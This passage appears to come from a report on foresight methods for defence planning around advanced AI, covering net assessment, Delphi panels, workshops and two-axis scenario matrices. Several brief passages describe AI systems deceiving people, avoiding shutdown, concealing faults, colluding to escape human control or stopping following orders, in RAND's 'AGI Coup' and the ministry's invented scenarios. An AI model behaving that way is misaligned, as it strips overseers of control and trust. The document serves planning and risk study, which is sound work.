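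AI systems that act on their own fit net assessment worst of all. Sytsma assumes that blocs can deploy AGI reliably and leaves out loss of control, so the leader in the model always benefits from its lead. If the leader's systems stopped following instructions, the leader might just be the first to have an accident. An AI system with its own aims would also be an odd competitor to assess, because it would have no twenty-year record to study and its developer could change its behaviour in the next round of training.

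Defenders of the method can fairly reply that nothing in it stops an analyst from treating an AI company as a competitor or asking what happens if both governments lose control, just as GM's analysts could have studied Toyota. Bracken argued that rivalry is only one of several forces in a competition and that analysts who look only at rivalry miss the others. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, said in 1990 that net assessments could be many-sided and could help planners with "what if" questions, according to a later review by USAID, the American aid agency. But a defence secretary commissions a comparison with China, and the analyst has to argue for anything wider.

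Sudden change is a harder problem for net assessment. Marshall's method suits tracking a missile build-up over twenty years, but a breakthrough in AI could invalidate a careful assessment before anyone has read it. The method still works well for the slower parts of the competition, such as expanding power grids, building chip factories and changing how ministries work.

Marshall's office did once study a sudden change directly, but it had to put aside much of its usual method and work more like scenario writers. In the early 1990s it asked whether precision weapons and information technology were about to transform warfare, an idea later called the revolution in military affairs. *Marshall at the Revolution* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) recounts that many people in the Pentagon expected such a shift after the 1991 Gulf War, and that in 1994 the defence secretary set up a group to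 coordinate work on it. In a foreword to the office's study, which the think tank CSBA later published, Marshall wrote that it was not a typical assessment. It used very little classified information and relied on speculation. It left the Pentagon with questions, such as what role allies would play and how to identify useful innovations, perhaps through war games and experimental units.

### The closing of the Office of Net Assessment

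Net assessment was hard to establish in the American government. Around the time James Schlesinger became director of central intelligence in 1973, the National Security Council's *Program for National Net Assessment* described bureaucratic obstacles and suggested abandoning the council's efforts unless something got going within a couple of months. Schlesinger soon moved to the Pentagon. He and Henry Kissinger agreed that year to create the Office of Net Assessment there, according to a history by Andrew Krepinevich, a former member of its staff, on the website of the think tank CNAS (2025).

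Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment on 13 March 2025. His memo reassigned all the staff and cancelled the related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Independent reported that Senator Chuck Grassley, who had urged the closure, called the office wasteful and ineffective and said that closing it would save more than $20 million a year. That is about 0.002% of the Pentagon's budget of roughly $850 billion.

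The charge of ineffectiveness is more serious and harder for outsiders to judge, because the office kept much of its work secret. In another version of the essay, on the Hudson Institute site, Krepinevich credited its dozen or so staff with foreseeing China's military challenge decades ahead. Bracken wrote that the office had identified Asia as an area of strategic competition in the 1980s. Both had worked with the office, and neither said how many of its warnings proved wrong. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that without the office the Pentagon would turn to short-term priorities and become worse at analysing Chinese strategy.

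The Pentagon had said from the start that it would bring the office back. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, promised to rebuild it "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities" (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, also mentioned plans to restructure and reopen it. In October 2025 Hegseth restored the office at a lower level and with a smaller budget.

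The Department of Defense has apparently not restored the director's post. Its list of senior positions for 2026 still records the office and the post as abolished on 13 March 2025, and lists James Baker as the last director. The director advised the secretary and deputy secretary of defence directly. Analysts in a lower-ranking office can use the same methods, but an unwelcome diagnosis now has to go through more officials before it reaches the secretary.

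## Gathering expert judgement: interviews, workshops and Delphi panels

Analysts can count chips and power stations, but they have to rely on expert judgement for questions such as when AI will take over AI research. They usually interview experts one at a time, bring them together in a workshop, or question them anonymously on a Delphi panel. These methods differ mainly in what each expert hears from the others before answering.

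### Three ways of asking

Suppose the European ministry with the borrowed American model wants to know how it might lose access. An analyst could interview experts, asking each the same eight or ten questions in the same order, and sort the answers by theme. People often say things in private that they would not say in front of a superior or a competitor.

The typical failure is that experts anchor on the interviewer's framing. If an analyst studying a ministry's dependence on an AI model first asks how likely Washington is to cut off access, the experts will talk about Washington and may not mention that the supplier could go bankrupt. It is better to ask first how the ministry could be without the model in 2030, and to show draft scenarios afterwards.

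Interviewees also never hear one another's answers. An engineer may say that a weaker model could replace the American one within a week, while the people who defend the networks think it would take a year. Neither has to respond to the other's view unless the analyst goes back to them with it.

In a workshop, experts can debate their views directly. A facilitator sends out a short background paper and has everyone write down their own answers before anyone speaks. Groups of five or six then work out how one event would lead to the next, and compare results. The typical failure is deference to rank. If a general says early on that Washington would never do this to an ally, a captain who disagrees will probably keep quiet. The facilitator can ask junior people to speak first, or ask the general to arrive after lunch.

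| | Interviews | Workshop | Delphi panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts learn from one another | Nothing, unless the analyst passes it on | Everything, along with names and ranks | A summary and some reasons, without names |
| Main cost | Many days of the analyst's time | A day of everyone's time at once | Weeks or months, and people who drop out |
| Typical failure | Anchoring on the interviewer's frame | Deference to rank | False consensus |
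| Best use | Finding out what to ask | Working out how events connect | Estimating dates and locating disagreement |

An analyst can also use these methods in sequence. Vicente-Oliva's *Participation of Civil Society in Security and Defense Foresight Exercises* describes a Spanish project on the future of the armed forces that began with interviews of 20 generals and admirals, 12 politicians and 14 company executives. The researchers then held three focus groups with 17 experts and finished with a two-round Delphi. This order makes sense because researchers can learn from the interviews which questions people misunderstand before they send out the Delphi questionnaire, which is hard to correct afterwards.

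### How a Delphi panel works

Delphi began as defence research, which RAND dates to the late 1940s. In an early exercise, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to act as Soviet planners choosing targets in American industry, and to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut arms production by a set amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds the highest was only about twice the lowest, though the estimates were never tested against a real attack.

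The procedure has changed little since then.

1. The organiser recruits a panel and does not tell the members who else is on it.
2. In the first round, members answer an open question, such as which developments in AI could matter most to the ministry by 2035.
3. The organiser merges the suggestions into a list and asks each member for a date or a probability for every item.
4. Members then see the group's median, which is the middle answer, and its interquartile range, which is the span covering the middle half of the answers. The organiser asks those outside the range for their reasons.
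5. Everyone reads the reasons, without names, and answers again.

The median suits this work because it remains usable when a member answers "never", which would make an average meaningless. Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

The organiser also needs a rule for when to stop. They can fix the number of rounds in advance or stop when the interquartile range is narrow enough, but the second rule keeps pressure on panellists until they agree. A safer rule is to stop when answers stop changing between rounds, because a panel that remains split can then report the split as its result. According to Vicente-Oliva, researchers have not settled whether to define consensus before the study begins. An organiser who defines it afterwards can choose a definition that fits almost any result.

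### Seven invented answers

In December 2026 the ministry asks seven people in what year AI will do most AI research. All the answers below are invented.

| Panellist | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory engineer | 2027 | 2028 |
| AI company executive | 2028 | 2029 |
| Chip analyst | 2029 | 2030 |
| University researcher | 2031 | 2031 |
| Defence scientist | 2034 | 2033 |
| Serving officer | 2040 | 2035 |
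| Economist | 2055 | 2050 |
| **Median** | **2031** | **2031** |
| **Interquartile range** | **2028–2040** | **2029–2035** |

When the seven answers are put in order, the median is the fourth, and the quartiles are the second and the sixth. After round one, the engineer's and the economist's answers fall outside the range between the quartiles, so the organiser asks them to explain. The engineer writes that AI agents already do most of the coding and run experiments overnight. The economist writes that laboratories will run short of computing power for experiments long before they run short of researchers.

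In round two the range shrinks from twelve years to six, but the median stays at 2031, so its error is the same whatever year turns out to be right. A minister who saw only the second column might wrongly conclude that the panel now knew twice as much. If the right year is 2040, the first range just includes it and the second misses it by five years.

The officer moved the furthest of those who started inside the range. The engineer's argument may have been persuasive, but an officer who knows little about AI may also have moved because the others seemed to know more. Anonymity stops panellists from deferring to the general, but they can still defer to the median. The organiser can tell persuasion from deference only by asking panellists why they moved.

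The panellists may also have interpreted the question differently. The engineer might count experiments run, while the economist might think about who decides what is worth studying. Rewording the question could bring their dates closer together without changing what either believes about AI.

The median is the least useful part of the result for scenario work. The economist's reason could support a scenario in which AI can do the research but nobody can supply enough computing power for it to matter much. An analyst who reports only "2031, give or take three years" leaves that scenario out.

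### What RAND's automation panel expected

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used Delphi to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, preventing war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

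The automation panel got some things about right, such as its forecast that shops would have direct links to banks for checking credit by the middle or late 1970s. It expected machine translation with correct grammar in the same years, but that took roughly four decades longer. These are some of its other final forecasts.

| Development | Median | Interquartile range | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
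| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Computers informed the planning, and people kept making the decisions |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | No machine could do this by 2000 |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Small trials, mostly to help paralysed patients |
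| International agreements that use automation's wealth to guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | 2018–2100 | No such agreement |

Nearly all the panellists thought that automation would cause a very serious unemployment problem, and a third expected social upheaval.

The IQ forecast shows how a panel can appear to converge. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked the question about IQ tests instead, which gave a median of 1995 and a range of 1985 to 2025. For the last round they specified that the machine only had to respond to printed questions, and the range shrank to 1984–2000. AI systems that could read such a test and do well on it arrived in the 2020s, within the wider range but well outside the final one.

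Much of the agreement therefore came from asking an easier question. The panel never agreed on the original question of which intelligence would matter most, which is closer to what a defence ministry needs to know today.

The panel's membership also changed between rounds. Fifteen panellists answered the third automation questionnaire and nineteen answered the fourth. Of everyone who took part in that panel, 15 per cent answered all four questionnaires and 42 per cent answered only one. Across four of the panels, the typical final range for questions asked more than once was five-eighths as wide as the first, but nobody can say how much of the narrowing came from people reconsidering and how much from new people and new wording.

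News can also change panellists' answers between rounds. Between June 1963 and January 1964, no member of the war panel who answered both times raised their estimate of the likelihood of a major war within ten years, and the typical member lowered it by a fifth. Gordon and Helmer thought events in those seven months had made people more optimistic. Several new models would be released during an AI panel on the same timetable, so answers in the last round might mostly reflect reactions to the latest one.

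Gordon and Helmer acknowledged other weaknesses. They had not pressed hard enough for the reasons behind minority opinions, and they had judged some items on which the panel disagreed widely to be less important and dropped them. One respondent complained that an expert's view was "diluted by a multitude of incompetent guessers".

RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) counts many of the 1964 forecasts as successes, including artificial organs and oral contraceptives. The contraceptive pill had been on sale in America since 1960, so predicting it in 1964 took little foresight. Together, the panels also expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984. A fair score would need a rule for choosing which forecasts to count, fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes.

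### Does Delphi do better than a meeting?

RAND tested Delphi on questions with checkable answers, such as almanac facts. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reported that opinions converged mainly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy rose with repetition. In one experiment, eight groups of about twenty students answered short-range prediction questions in two rounds. The groups improved on about the same share of questions as they had in almanac tests, and got worse on about half as many.

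The experiments also suggest why this works. People whose first answers were far from the median moved more, and how far they moved also depended on their distance from the truth. The group will improve if those who know the answer keep to it while those who are guessing move towards the middle. This requires someone to know the answer. One of twenty students may well remember the length of the Nile, but nobody on the ministry's panel can yet know when AI will take over AI research.

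The spread of experts' estimates before any feedback carries some information about their accuracy. In RAND's tests, groups that disagreed more in the first round also made larger errors on average. If seven people all say 2030 without comparing notes, that is weak evidence for 2030, and it is weaker still if they have seen one another's answers. An organiser should therefore publish the first-round range alongside the final one.

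The few studies that compare Delphi with ordinary meetings mostly favour Delphi. Gene Rowe and George Wright, who reviewed the research around 2000, counted five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than groups that simply talked, one in which they were less accurate, and two ties. They found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured group methods. A ministry could probably get much of the benefit in a single afternoon by having people write down their estimates, discuss their reasons, and then vote in secret.

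This evidence concerns accuracy on questions with short, checkable answers. It does not show that Delphi produces better scenarios, which depend on how events connect. A questionnaire is a poor way to explore those connections, because each answer comes back weeks later with no chance to discuss it.

### Two workshops on AI in 2025

In spring 2025 Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, held a workshop on AI and national security. Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues (2025) wrote the resulting study, *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI*, for the Dutch intelligence service AIVD and the national authority for digital infrastructure. They also interviewed experts to establish the state of AI at the time.

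The Clingendael Institute's *Scenarios for the next three to five years* describes a workshop with people from think tanks, the Dutch government and the AI industry. Participants were given a two-by-two grid of futures, which differed in how much access the Netherlands had to advanced AI and in how disruptively AI had developed. They were asked to imagine what each future would mean for national security. As in the 2023 RAND study by Pavel and colleagues, someone else had already chosen how the futures differed.

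The team kept the three futures that differed most from the present. In one, open models give terrorists and foreign states much the same tools as the Dutch government. In another, AI agents spread through the whole economy. In the third, Europe depends entirely on American or Chinese systems. The team dropped the future closest to 2025, in which AI develops less disruptively and the Netherlands has little access to it. This makes the set more stimulating to read. However, a lot of expensive plans look worst in a future where not much changes, and a ministry using the set never tests its plans against one.

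The Clingendael Institute explicitly excluded AGI from the scope of *Taking stock* before it consulted any experts. One of the ten lessons it drew from those conversations was that the real risk lies in how people embed AI in society, not in AI itself. Another was that the independence of AI agents makes events less predictable. A researcher who worries about losing control of AI would have disputed the first lesson and started from the second.

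That worry was prominent a few months later at a roundtable in the US Capitol in September 2025, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). About 80 people attended from government, security institutions, universities, industry and civil society. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, was its partner and funder. Participants discussed systems that deceive people or avoid being shut down, and the policy options that followed included wargames and contingency plans for a loss of control.

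Both groups included officials, think-tank staff and people from the AI industry. The Dutch study left out AGI and the American one was about it, which probably explains more of the gap between their findings than any difference in participants.

Speakers at the American roundtable described AGI in three quite different ways: as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, as "deception machines" that leave governments unsure what is true, and as a system that automates automation itself. A Delphi organiser who wanted a date for AGI would have had to pick one definition before sending the questionnaire, and might never have learned about the other two.

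The Federation of American Scientists reports what "several speakers" thought and what participants "broadly agreed", so readers can't tell how many of the 80 participants held each view. The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. This protects speakers from being named in the press, but a boss or an important customer in the room still hears what they say. A secret ballot at the end would have helped with both problems.

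### Whom to ask

There is surprisingly little historical evidence that choosing the best-qualified experts for a panel, as organisers usually do, makes its forecasts more accurate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' published predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specific expertise made no difference to accuracy, and general technical expertise made little at best. Predictions about a technology's effects were also significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

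Defence scenarios about advanced AI are mostly about its effects. AI engineers can explain what current systems do and where they fail, which is reason enough to consult them, but this expertise does not necessarily help them predict how Congress will react to the theft of a model.

RAND's student experiments point somewhat the other way. Groups whose members rated themselves more knowledgeable about a question tended to answer it more accurately. But the questions were short-range or factual, so knowledge helped directly. A sensible compromise is to ask panellists to rate their knowledge of each question and check whether those who rate themselves highly answer differently.

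The next table is argument and not measurement. It follows from what each group works on and what it stands to lose.

| Group | Tends to add | Tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AI engineers | What models can do now, and what may come next | How ministries buy things and how allies bargain |
| Serving officers | What a unit does when its software fails | Futures in which their own service matters less |
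| Regional specialists | How Beijing or Taipei would read a move | Technical change faster than political change |
| AI company staff | Contract terms, costs and products not yet released | Futures in which the state takes over or customers leave |
| Allies | What they would do if they lost access first | Quarrels that would embarrass the alliance |
| Citizens | What the public will put up with | Classified facts and technical detail |

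Secrecy makes some of these gaps worse. Gordon and Helmer found that members of the weapons panel who knew about secret projects had to hold back, while the others did not know what was already under way. Company staff who have seen unreleased AI models are in the same position today as the panel members who had to hold back. An interview suits them better than a workshop because at least no competitors are present.

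The 1964 study, whose respondents included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, also shows that a distinguished panel can be lopsided. Its 82 respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 5 writers and only one military officer, although two of the six panels dealt with war and weapons. Gordon and Helmer later regretted not having a panel on international relations. The ministry would need one too, because its biggest uncertainty is what an ally will do.

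Defence studies leave out citizens more often than any other group. In the Spanish Delphi, the share of panellists who expected the public to take a greater part in defence policy by 2035 rose from 63 to 77 per cent between rounds. The share who expected defence to appear more regularly on parliament's agenda rose from 51 to 81 per cent. Yet Vicente-Oliva reports that no expert in the focus groups or the Delphi suggested a specific way to involve the public.

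The number of people answering probably changed between rounds, so part of the rise may reflect which panellists dropped out. The second-round percentages fit a panel of 26, but 51 per cent does not, because 13 out of 26 is 50 per cent and 14 is 54. The panellists were also experts forecasting that other people would become more involved, and some may have been politely expressing a hope.

The case for including citizens is that they make decisions more legitimate and raise concerns that specialists miss. For example, officials planning a national AI model may treat a new data centre as a matter of money and electricity, while the people who live next to it may block it. The main objection is cost. Vicente-Oliva applied a published checklist for public participation to defence and found that defence met none of the conditions for low cost and only one for high benefit, reducing hostility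 towards the government. Surveys reach a wide range of people but often get few replies on subjects that do not interest them. Workshops allow discussion, but participants may conform to the dominant view and cannot see classified material. Vicente-Oliva proposes consulting informed citizens on some issues and specialists on others. The study does not test whether this would produce better foresight.

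If the ministry can fund one extra precaution, it could put the same question to two separately recruited panels, say one of engineers and one of officers and regional specialists. Gordon and Helmer did something similar when their science and automation panels both estimated when brains would be linked to computers, and the medians were ten years apart. Suppose the ministry's engineers settle on 2029 and the other panel on 2040, each with a range of only three years. Each panel would look confident on its own, and only someone who had seen both results would know that the date was still very uncertain.

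## Building a two-axis matrix

Most analysts turn a long list of uncertain drivers into a few futures by picking two critical uncertainties, crossing them as axes, and writing one scenario for each of the four quadrants. Wack tried this matrix at Shell and found it unhelpful, but it became popular anyway. Bishop, Hines and Collins noted in *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) that consultants and organisations had come to use it by default for all their scenario work.

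### The procedure

The European ministry with the borrowed American model wants to know how to keep its networks checked until 2035. Its analysts have scored their drivers and questioned their experts, and would now take the following steps.

1. Pick two critical uncertainties.
2. Fix the two ends of each axis. They should be extreme but still plausible, and specific enough that people in 2035 could agree which end they were nearer.
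3. Test whether the axes are independent, by asking whether knowing the result on one would change anyone's expectations about the other.
4. Fill the four cells. For each, list what else would be true there, such as the state of the alliance or the size of the ministry's budget.
5. Name the cells. Short, neutral names work best, because officials will not want to spend an afternoon on a scenario called "Nightmare".
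6. Write each one up as a story, with dates, events and the people who make the decisions.

Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde (2022), in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, describe a common eight-stage version of the method. In their invented example, a mining company that supplies battery makers wants to know what it will be worth in five years. It groups related drivers into one factor, the number of electric cars sold, which ranges from 20 million to 100 million. It then builds the matrix with car sales on one axis and the interest rate, from –2 to 15 per cent, on the other.

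In this version, the company sets end points for all its main factors before it chooses the two axes. The order matters because a team unsure how high car sales could go can move the upper end. The remaining uncertainty is about which end the result will be nearer, and Derbyshire and colleagues argue that analysts should rank the factors by this uncertainty.

They also argue against using probabilities for the ranking, and borrow an example to explain why. Miss Julie has to bet on three tennis matches. She has often watched both players in the first match and expects it to be very close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She might give every player a 50 per cent chance, though she has far more evidence about the first match than about the others.

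Derbyshire and colleagues suggest ranking factors by what the economist John Maynard Keynes called evidential weight, roughly the amount of relevant evidence behind a judgement. The best axes are then important factors with little evidence behind them. For the ministry, a close American election resembles the first match, since analysts have decades of results and polls. Whether AI will take over AI research is more like the second. If Washington has already secretly decided whether allies will get next year's models, the question resembles the third match, and the ministry should try to find out the answer before building an axis on it. Evidence is also hard to measure, because a hundred articles about the future of AI may all repeat the same three arguments.

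### A worked example

Washington's willingness to share its best models got the highest score in the ministry's invented ranking. It would still make a poor axis here, because it is too close to what the ministry wants to explain. Two of the four scenarios would start by assuming that the ministry had lost access to the models, so the writers would not have to work out why.

The analysts therefore look for factors that might change Washington's mind, and choose two as the axes: how fast AI improves and which state leads. Progress is fast if AI runs most AI research by 2035 and a model is out of date within three months. It is slow if people still direct most of that research and a two-year-old model still does the ministry's work well. The leading state is the one whose developers have the strongest models.

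| | United States leads | China leads |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | **The Long Lease.** American models stay slightly ahead. The ministry renews its contract every spring, at a higher price each time. Its own specialists retire, and it does not replace them because the model has never failed. | **Good Enough.** Cheap electricity and wide use in industry help China edge ahead. Its developers still give models away. The ministry can run one on its own machines, but spends years checking it for hidden flaws. |
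| **Fast progress** | **The Waiting List.** AI does the research at American laboratories, which have the most chips. Washington gives each new model to its own agencies first, and allies wait five months. Attackers exploit flaws that the ministry's older model cannot find. | **The Forbidden Upgrade.** Chinese researchers find a method that needs far fewer chips, and their AI improves it faster than others can copy it. Beijing offers Europe access. Washington threatens to stop sharing intelligence with any ally that accepts. |

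The ministry can now test its plan for forty specialists and a weaker backup model. The plan works in both futures where AI improves slowly. In both futures where it improves quickly, the backup model is useless within months and forty people cannot keep up with the attacks. On these assumptions, the plan's success depends more on how fast AI improves than on which country is ahead, though the ministry has probably spent more time discussing the countries.

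The chip-saving method in "The Forbidden Upgrade" is there to explain how China got round its shortage of advanced chips.

### Why independence matters

*How to build foresight scenarios* (Nova, 2006) relays instructions to choose two "orthogonal" axes, meaning that a move along one implies nothing about the other. A small calculation with illustrative figures shows why.

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of fast progress and a 0.6 chance that the United States leads. If the two are independent, the chance of fast progress with China in the lead is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20.

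The two axes may well be linked, however. If AI does the research, the country with the most chips can run the most AI researchers, which currently favours America. Slow progress would give China time to build chip factories. Suppose the chance of an American lead is 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.4 if it is slow. The overall chance is still 0.6, but the probabilities of the four cells change.

| | Independent axes | Linked axes |
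|---|---|---|
| Fast, United States leads | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Fast, China leads | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Slow, United States leads | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Slow, China leads | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The two Chinese futures start out equally likely, but linking the axes makes one three times as likely as the other. Looking at each axis separately would show no difference between the two columns.

Whether the axes are linked can change a decision. Suppose the ministry could pay €10 million for an arrangement that would save it €80 million, but only in "The Forbidden Upgrade". If the axes are independent, the expected saving is €16 million and the arrangement is worth buying, but if they are linked, the expected saving falls to €8 million, which is less than the arrangement costs.

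If the two axes are linked strongly enough, one cell of the matrix has no possible scenario. If fast progress guaranteed an American lead, "The Forbidden Upgrade" could not happen and the ministry would have only three scenarios. Two axes can also turn out to be the same uncertainty under different names. Serious Insights' *The Scenario Planning Matrix* describes a project for the University System of Georgia in which several uncertainties were proxies for one another, so the story would have been much the same whichever one the team used.

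Few forces in world politics are fully independent of each other, and a weak link between the axes does little harm. An unlikely cell may even be the most useful one to write, since surprises come from futures that people had dismissed. The analyst should keep such a cell and explain in the story what broke the link. In "The Forbidden Upgrade", the explanation is a chip-saving method. People can also disagree about the direction of the link. If fast progress came from a method like that, it would favour whoever found it, which might be China.

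Some planners would not accept the calculation. Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because they require a complete list of outcomes that cannot overlap, as Derbyshire and colleagues explain. The probabilities in the ministry's four cells add up to 1 only because every future has to count as an American or a Chinese lead, however small the gap.

"Which state leads" has a serious weakness as an axis. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the competition passes through four phases, and both countries have AGI in the last. CNAS also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment, in which case the two governments might not know who was ahead. The country that builds AGI first would still have to turn it into wealth and influence, and might fail to do so.

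### RAND's eight scenarios

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, uses a larger grid. One axis is centralisation, which separates worlds where one actor leads AGI development from worlds where several race closely. The other has four geopolitical outcomes. The grid below adds a short summary of what brings about each outcome in the paper.

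| Outcome | Several actors race | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| AGI empowers the United States | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** allies adopt AGI quickly and keep chips from their rivals | **The New '90s:** AI favours attackers, so Washington takes direct control of it |
| AGI empowers US adversaries | **Cold War 2:** high costs keep most countries out, and China draws level | **Authoritarian Advantage:** AGI helps autocrats govern, while automation and disinformation divide America |
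| AGI weakens both | **The Wild Frontier:** AGI becomes cheap enough for companies, criminals and radicals | **The AGI Coup:** AI systems work together to escape human control |
| AGI development halts | **The Corked Bottle:** an accident leads to a treaty | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China fears falling behind for good and risks a war |

The team read the research, drafted scenarios, and then interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. The drafts they showed interviewees had a different structure from the final matrix, based on whether people managed to govern AGI. Interviewees kept returning to centralisation, which the team also liked because American policy, such as export controls on chips, can affect it. The matrix's four outcomes replaced a simple split between America winning and losing, which the experts disliked.

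The new axes left no place for the draft "New Renaissance", in which people keep AGI under control, science flourishes and no country wins. The final set includes "The Corked Bottle" under the same name, as well as scenarios that closely resemble the drafts about AI dominance and powerful non-state actors. It has nothing similar to "New Renaissance" because every column in which AGI arrives requires at least one side to gain or lose power.

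Pavel and colleagues chose futures for their large impact rather than their likelihood, and included some they considered improbable. They reasoned that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it. The share of scenarios that depict an outcome is therefore not an estimate of its probability. For example, two of the eight scenarios depict a halt, but that does not mean a halt has a one-in-four chance.

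The outcome axis lets officials see most of the results they worry about in one table, and it required the writers to find a route to each, even when none was obvious. Unlike the 2023 RAND study by Pavel and colleagues, the 2025 set includes futures in which AI escapes control or AI development stops. The team also set out the assumptions behind every scenario, drawing on assumption-based planning, a RAND method for finding the beliefs that a plan depends on.

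But a matrix with outcomes on one axis shows little about what causes them. The grid cannot support the team's conclusion that centralisation is perhaps the most crucial factor in how AGI develops. The team set out to fill every cell, so all four outcomes would appear under both levels of centralisation even if centralisation made no difference. The grid also doesn't show what separates "Cold War 2" from "The Wild Frontier", since both have several actors. The text explains that AGI is expensive in the first and cheap in the second.

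Cost also affects how centralised development is. The paper acknowledges that its axes are not fully independent, since centralisation and geopolitical decisions influence each other. A grid of causes and outcomes needs some dependence, because policymakers would have no reason to care about centralisation if it did not affect the outcome. An analyst using such a grid needs to know how strong the link is, but eight stories of equal length do not show this.

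Some stories also fit their cells badly. The "halted" outcome is defined as having no effect on geopolitics, yet in "The Corked Bottle" America and China both evade the treaty and secretly keep working on AGI. "Mushroom Cloud Computing" stops at the threat of war and never describes how AGI development ends. "The AGI Coup" is in the row for a single leading actor, although several companies are racing in it.

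The grid's biggest gap is a future in which America and China both gain. Pavel and colleagues considered this as a fifth outcome, but folded it into the first two because such gains often favour one side. As a result, "Cold War 2", where the two countries have roughly equal AGI and armed forces, oddly counts as a future that empowers America's adversaries, because China has gained ground.

An official in Washington may well see parity as a loss, but for the European ministry, parity is very different from Chinese dominance. If the two powers are level, the ministry can still buy from its ally, and may even get better terms because both powers want customers. The ministry would miss this difference if it tested its plans only against the labels in the table.

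### Changing one axis

To find out what its matrix leaves out, the ministry can keep the speed of progress as one axis and replace the other, "which state leads". The next table shows two possible replacements: whether people can control AI, and whether governments control the companies that make it.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep control of AI** | The ministry tests each new model for months before using it. | New models arrive every few weeks, and the ministry relies on automated tests that its staff can still check. |
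| **AI escapes control** | Staff approve whatever the model recommends. After ten years nobody can run the networks without it, or notice when it conceals a fault. | AI systems guarding the networks of several countries stop following orders within the same week. |
| **Companies act independently** | The supplier drops the ministry because it is a small and demanding customer. | One company decides which governments get its newest model, and some of them offer it territory and tax exemptions. |
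| **Governments control the companies** | Diplomats settle the ministry's access in a treaty that lasts for years. | Washington takes over the laboratories, and the ministry's contract ends overnight. |

With controllability as the second axis, the danger can come from the model itself, even if the supplier is friendly and the contract is secure. The matrix no longer includes "The Forbidden Upgrade". An American lead and a Chinese lead fall into the same cell if people can control the systems equally well, and the matrix no longer shows the ministry's quarrel with its ally.

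Speed and controllability are probably linked too, because faster progress leaves less time for testing. But a team should still include the future in which AI advances slowly and escapes control. Pavel and colleagues point out that people might voluntarily hand authority to AI to gain efficiency, which doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. They also describe automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's judgement, which is more common when people have to decide quickly or can't easily check the answer.

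The axis about companies and governments produces a different set of futures, in which the supplier has its own interests. The ministry left those interests out when it asked only about America and China. This axis also separates two futures in the 2023 RAND study, one in which American companies lead and one in which Washington seizes control. The study's consortium of governments and companies would fall somewhere in the middle. But its "Chinese Surprise", in which the Chinese state and its companies pool their resources, would fall at the same end as an American takeover. The axis leaves out AI systems that resist control, unless a writer adds them to one of the stories.

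The ministry's plan looks different in each matrix. In the first, where the second axis was which state leads, forty specialists were too few to matter if AI advances quickly. But if the AI systems stop following orders, the forty may be the only people who can disconnect them and restore basic services by hand. The second model could help or add to the trouble, depending on whether it shares the fault. If Washington takes over the laboratories, the plan gives the ministry a few months to negotiate. A minister could reasonably cancel the training after seeing only the first matrix, but would probably expand it after seeing only the second.

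Which of the three second axes to use depends on the decision the scenarios are meant to inform. Diplomats will tend to suggest an axis about countries, safety researchers one about control, and procurement officers one about companies. The chair can therefore take about an hour to let each group draw its own matrix before anyone chooses.

### The argument over the method

Critics mainly object that two factors are too few. Roth and colleagues (2024) argue that even sophisticated designs often reduce the future to two key factors, so standard scenario planning systematically leaves things out. They propose a digital method that can handle any number of factors.

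Defenders of the method can answer that the axes only organise the scenarios. In the procedure Derbyshire and colleagues describe, the team adds details to each corner from everything it has discussed, so the other drivers still appear in the stories. In the ministry's matrix, for example, Washington's sharing policy is generous in "The Long Lease" and strict in "The Waiting List".

This answer is only partly convincing, because a driver can take only one value in each story. In the ministry's matrix, Washington holds back its best models when progress is fast and shares them when it is slow. The set has no story in which Washington shares freely during fast progress, although that might be the future worth working for. The writers have assumed, without saying so, how one driver affects another, and readers may mistake that assumption for a finding.

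FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a guide from a network of artists and researchers, adds that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. The ministry's first matrix has this fault, because in all four corners the ministry still gets its model from America or China, much as it could in 2026. FoAM considers the exaggeration partly useful, since it can make the current situation easier to see.

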